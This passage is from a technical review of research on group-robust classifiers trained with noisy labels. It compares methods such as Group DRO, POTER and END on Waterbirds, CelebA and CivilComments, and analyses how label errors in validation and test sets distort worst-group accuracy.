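The way the groups were defined probably doesn't explain why the two studies' scores differ. Qiao and Low defined the groups before adding noise, so their groups followed the true classes. Jo and colleagues don't state whether they used the true or the noisy classes, but Group DRO's drop to 54% and 52% at higher noise rates is consistent with groups based on noisy classes. If so, Qiao and Low had the cleaner groups but the lower score, when cleaner groups should have raised it.

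Tuning can explain part of the gap. With clean labels, Group DRO reached 84.9% in Qiao and Low's experiment, which searched over 20 random settings, compared with 90.6% in the table.

The rest may come from the test labels. If a coding error flipped Qiao and Low's test labels once for each of the four environments, as the pattern of their results suggests, the measured 61.9% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 79%. Their Group DRO would then be six points ahead of the one in the table instead of eleven behind. This is a conjecture, but it means we can't tell from the published numbers which of the two runs was better.

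A comparison within one study avoids most of these problems. Qiao and Low gave Group DRO and group-balanced ordinary training the same groups, tuning budget and test labels, and found them half a point apart at 10% noise. For the same reason, POTER's lead over kNN-RAD is better established than its lead over END. kNN-RAD did much better in its developers' own tests, but there the network learned from clean labels.

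### Choosing the settings with clean validation data

Each method has settings, such as how often to copy the selected images, and most experiments choose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group annotations. Joshi and colleagues trained over 5,000 models on data without added noise and found that a poor choice of settings could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70%, even within a carefully chosen range. They drew 16 random combinations of settings for each method, picked the three with the best worst-group validation accuracy, and ran each of those combinations three more times with different random seeds.

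The results of the noise experiments therefore depend heavily on clean validation labels. With them, the experimenter can see when a method has started to emphasize wrong labels and choose a weaker emphasis or an earlier version of the network. But someone whose training labels are 20% wrong will often have equally bad validation labels.

The Waterbirds validation set, for example, has 467 landbirds and 133 waterbirds on land, and nearly the same numbers on water. If 10% of the labels were flipped, the observed group "waterbirds on land" would contain about 120 waterbirds and 47 landbirds. A flawless classifier would identify the 47 landbirds correctly, but these predictions would count as errors, so its measured accuracy in this group would be only 72%.

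A worse classifier can score higher. Suppose it recognizes every waterbird but also calls one landbird in five a waterbird. It gets some of the mislabeled landbirds "right", and its measured worst-group accuracy is 78%. The following table gives the flawless classifier's score and the best possible score at each noise rate, for classifiers that ignore the background:

| Validation labels flipped | Score of a flawless classifier | Best possible score | Landbirds that the best-scoring classifier gets wrong |
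|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 78% | 20% |
| 20% | 53% | 67% | 29% |
| 30% | 40% | 60% | 33% |

Above about 22% noise, random guessing has higher worst-group accuracy on the noisy labels than a flawless classifier, because guessing scores 50% in every group. Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would then favor models that tend to label every image a waterbird.

Average accuracy doesn't have this problem. If a share η of the labels flip at random, a classifier with true accuracy a scores η + (1 − 2η)a on average, so a better classifier still gets a higher score. Selecting by average accuracy could work on Waterbirds, where half of the validation birds are on the unusual background and a classifier that relied on the background would score 50%. Jo and colleagues tried it with clean labels, in the variant of POTER without group annotations, and lost less than two points. It would probably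 fail on CelebA, where blond men make up only 0.9% of the validation images, because a classifier could misclassify all of them and lose less than a point of average accuracy.

Researchers can also correct the group accuracies if they know the noise rate and have annotated backgrounds. For each background, they measure how often the model predicts "waterbird" for images labeled "waterbird" and for images labeled "landbird". These two rates give two equations, which can be solved for the rates among actual waterbirds and actual landbirds. However, the correction amplifies random error and assumes that the noise is symmetric.

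Jo and colleagues came closest to testing a noisy validation set when they flipped labels in POTER's reference set, which comes from the validation data. The paper doesn't make clear whether they also used the flipped labels to choose settings. If they didn't, the test measured only how POTER's weights respond to wrong labels, and choosing settings with noisy labels would be an additional problem.

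### Errors in the test labels

Wrong test labels change the scores even when they don't change the classifier. The effect is largest on Colored MNIST, where 25% of the test labels are wrong. A classifier that uses only the digit's shape and recognizes the true class with probability a gets a measured accuracy of

0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a.

Each percentage point below the 75% ceiling in measured accuracy therefore corresponds to two points of true accuracy. The formula converts SSA's 71.1% and POTER's 72.5% to true accuracies of 92% and 95%, which widens the gap between them from 1.4 points to about 3.

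Jo and colleagues also ran POTER on a version of the data set without label noise, where it reached 98.4%. According to the formula, a classifier that good would score 74.2% on the standard test labels. Wrong test labels therefore account for about 24 of the 26 points between POTER's two results, and label noise in training accounts for only about two.

Waterbirds also has label errors, because three landbird species are labeled as waterbirds. The data set's 11,788 images cover 200 species, or about 59 images per species, so about 177 images are mislabeled. Roughly 87 of these are in the test set, half of them on land. If waterbirds are as common in the test set as in the validation set, the test group "waterbirds on land" has about 640 images, and about 7% of them show landbirds.

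A flawless classifier would therefore score about 93% in this group. The best published results are almost exactly that high, such as the 92.9% that Deep Feature Reweighting reaches with clean training labels. A classifier can still score above 93%, because the same three species are also mislabeled in the training set and it can learn the error.

The size of this effect depends on whether a method learns the error. If two classifiers both recognize 90% of the real waterbirds on land, but only one has learned to call the three species waterbirds, that one's measured accuracy is about 91% and the other's is about 84%. The gap is twice POTER's lead over END on Waterbirds at 30% noise, and it puts any method that succeeds in ignoring wrong labels at a disadvantage.

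These errors differ from the noise that experimenters add. Each bird's background in Waterbirds was chosen according to its class label, so most of the training set's landbirds mislabeled as waterbirds appear on water. The background therefore matches the wrong label in these images, as color does in Colored MNIST.

Northcutt and colleagues found a similar problem in standard image benchmarks. Large networks reproduced systematic labeling errors more often than small ones, which raised their scores on the original labels and lowered their scores on the corrected ones. Correcting the errors didn't change the models' ranking. But on ImageNet with corrected labels, the small ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of originally mislabeled test images rose by 6%.

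### Why small groups distort the score

Random errors in test labels do the most damage in small groups, for the same reason that they contaminate small groups in training. If r is the number of images of the other class on the same background for each true member of the group, and a share ε of the test labels flip at random, a flawless classifier scores

(1 − ε) / (1 − ε + rε).

In the validation sets, r is about 3.5 for waterbirds on land and 45 for blond men. If the test sets have the same proportions, a flawless classifier would get these scores:

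| Random errors in the test labels | Waterbirds on land | Blond men |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 81% |
| 1% | 97% | 69% |
| 3.3% | 89% | 39% |

The last row uses the average error rate that Northcutt and colleagues estimated for ten common test sets, which did not include Waterbirds or CelebA. Purely random errors must be much rarer in CelebA, at most about 0.2% by this formula, because POTER reaches 90.4% there. But hair color has many borderline cases, and a classifier can learn the annotators' habits along with their mistakes.

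Chance also affects accuracy in a group this small. The test set has about 180 images of blond men, so each image changes the group's accuracy by more than half a point, which is more than POTER's 0.4-point lead over END at 30% noise. An accuracy of 78% on 180 images has a standard error of about three points. For an accuracy of 85% on 640 images of waterbirds on land, the standard error is about 1.4 points.

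Repeating the training with other random seeds doesn't reduce this error, because every run uses the same test images. So the published spreads between runs, often below one point, make the results look more precise than they are. The error in comparing two methods is smaller when both are tested on the same images and fail on mostly the same ones. If their predictions differ on 18 of the 180 men, the difference between their scores still has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

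### Larger data sets and more classes

The largest data set in the noise experiments of Jo and colleagues contains text. CivilComments has 269,038 training comments, and the task is to detect toxic ones. The shortcut is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or gender. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, was:

| | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 69.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 50.1 |
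| AFR | 66.2 | 64.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| kNN-RAD | 69.6 | 65.0 | 62.7 | 62.9 |
| POTER | 71.0 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 63.1 |

On CivilComments, AFR, kNN-RAD and POTER are level at 30% noise, and AFR is slightly ahead at 20%, although it lost 35 points on Waterbirds. Jo and colleagues explain that the main imbalance in CivilComments is between toxic and non-toxic comments, not between groups within a class. AFR balances the classes, and under noise, tuning on the validation data selects a setting that gives hard examples almost no extra weight. The ranking on Waterbirds and CelebA therefore depends partly on the kind of imbalance those data sets share.

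Results on CivilComments also differ between papers. kNN-RAD's clean score is 69.6% in Jo and colleagues' experiment and 81.0% in Stromberg and colleagues'. Jo and colleagues take the minimum over 16 overlapping groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each of eight identities. Stromberg and colleagues record only whether a comment mentions any minority identity, which gives four groups. A minimum over more and smaller groups will usually be lower.

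More classes should make some methods more tolerant of symmetric noise. Suppose a method gives the images that a first model misclassifies w times the weight of the others, as JTT does. With K classes, the wrong labels spread over K − 1 alternatives, so no single wrong class outweighs the right one until the noise rate exceeds

(K − 1) / (K − 1 + w).

For JTT's weight of 51, this threshold is 2% with two classes, 6% with four and 15% with ten, so two-class benchmarks are an unusually hard test for such methods. The advantage of having more classes would shrink with real labeling errors, which tend to confuse a class with only one or two similar ones.

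More classes and groups make the shortcut problem harder. Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoSun, which has four classes and 16 groups, and tested methods on it without added label noise. Worst-group accuracy was 29.3% with ordinary training, 55.8% with JTT, 68.7% with SSA and 69.9% with group balancing. Even before label noise is added, the last three methods score much lower here than on Waterbirds, where they reach roughly 85% to 89% with clean labels.

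Qiao and Low added label noise to data sets with up to 65 classes, but they measured average accuracy on images in an unfamiliar style instead of worst-group accuracy. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects, Group DRO and IRM lost almost the same amount of accuracy when noise rose from 10% to 25%, although their objectives are very different. Group DRO fell from 61.3% to 54.1%, and IRM from 61.2% to 53.9%.

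*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on whether the signals that END and POTER use exist outside the standard benchmarks. It tested how well several scores rank minority images ahead of majority images. Uncertainty, which END uses, was clearly better than chance on all five data sets compared. Scores based on distances between image features worked on simple data but not on harder photographs. On a version of UrbanCars, where objects near a car are the shortcut, distance to the class center did no better than chance (5.2% average precision, compared with 5.0% for a random order).

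This is indirect evidence in favor of END's approach for harder data. The experiment examined images to choose smaller training sets, not to correct for wrong labels. POTER also uses feature distances differently, comparing the training images with an annotated reference and accounting for how common each kind of image is. Plain distance weights had done much worse than POTER even on Waterbirds.

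### Vision transformers and image-text models

Nearly all the image results under both faults come from ResNet-50. Jo and colleagues used a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, only to supply features for POTER's weights, and only with clean training labels. Worst-group accuracy was three points lower with these features than with the default ones, while average accuracy rose from 92.7% to 95.2%.

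Image-text models could avoid part of the problem. CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million images and their captions, and can classify an image by comparing it with written class names. Used this way, it needs no labeled images from the task, so wrong training labels can't affect it, though it may still have learned shortcuts from the captions.

*From What to How* (2025) compares this kind of classification with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image features. The versions that used class names were less easily misled by spurious features, and larger models did better. But the class-name versions had more trouble with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with text in the image. Dropping the training labels thus replaces one source of error with another, although more detailed class descriptions helped.

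Practitioners with a noisy training set may still want to use it to adapt an image-text model. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) describes a way to do this without group annotations. An image-text model predicts the shortcut feature, such as the background, from the image and a text description. The method combines this prediction with the class label to form groups, then uses the groups to tune the prompt that represents each class.

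Wrong class labels wouldn't affect the guess about the background, but they would still put images into the wrong groups, as they do with human annotations. Improving the background model wouldn't correct the class labels.
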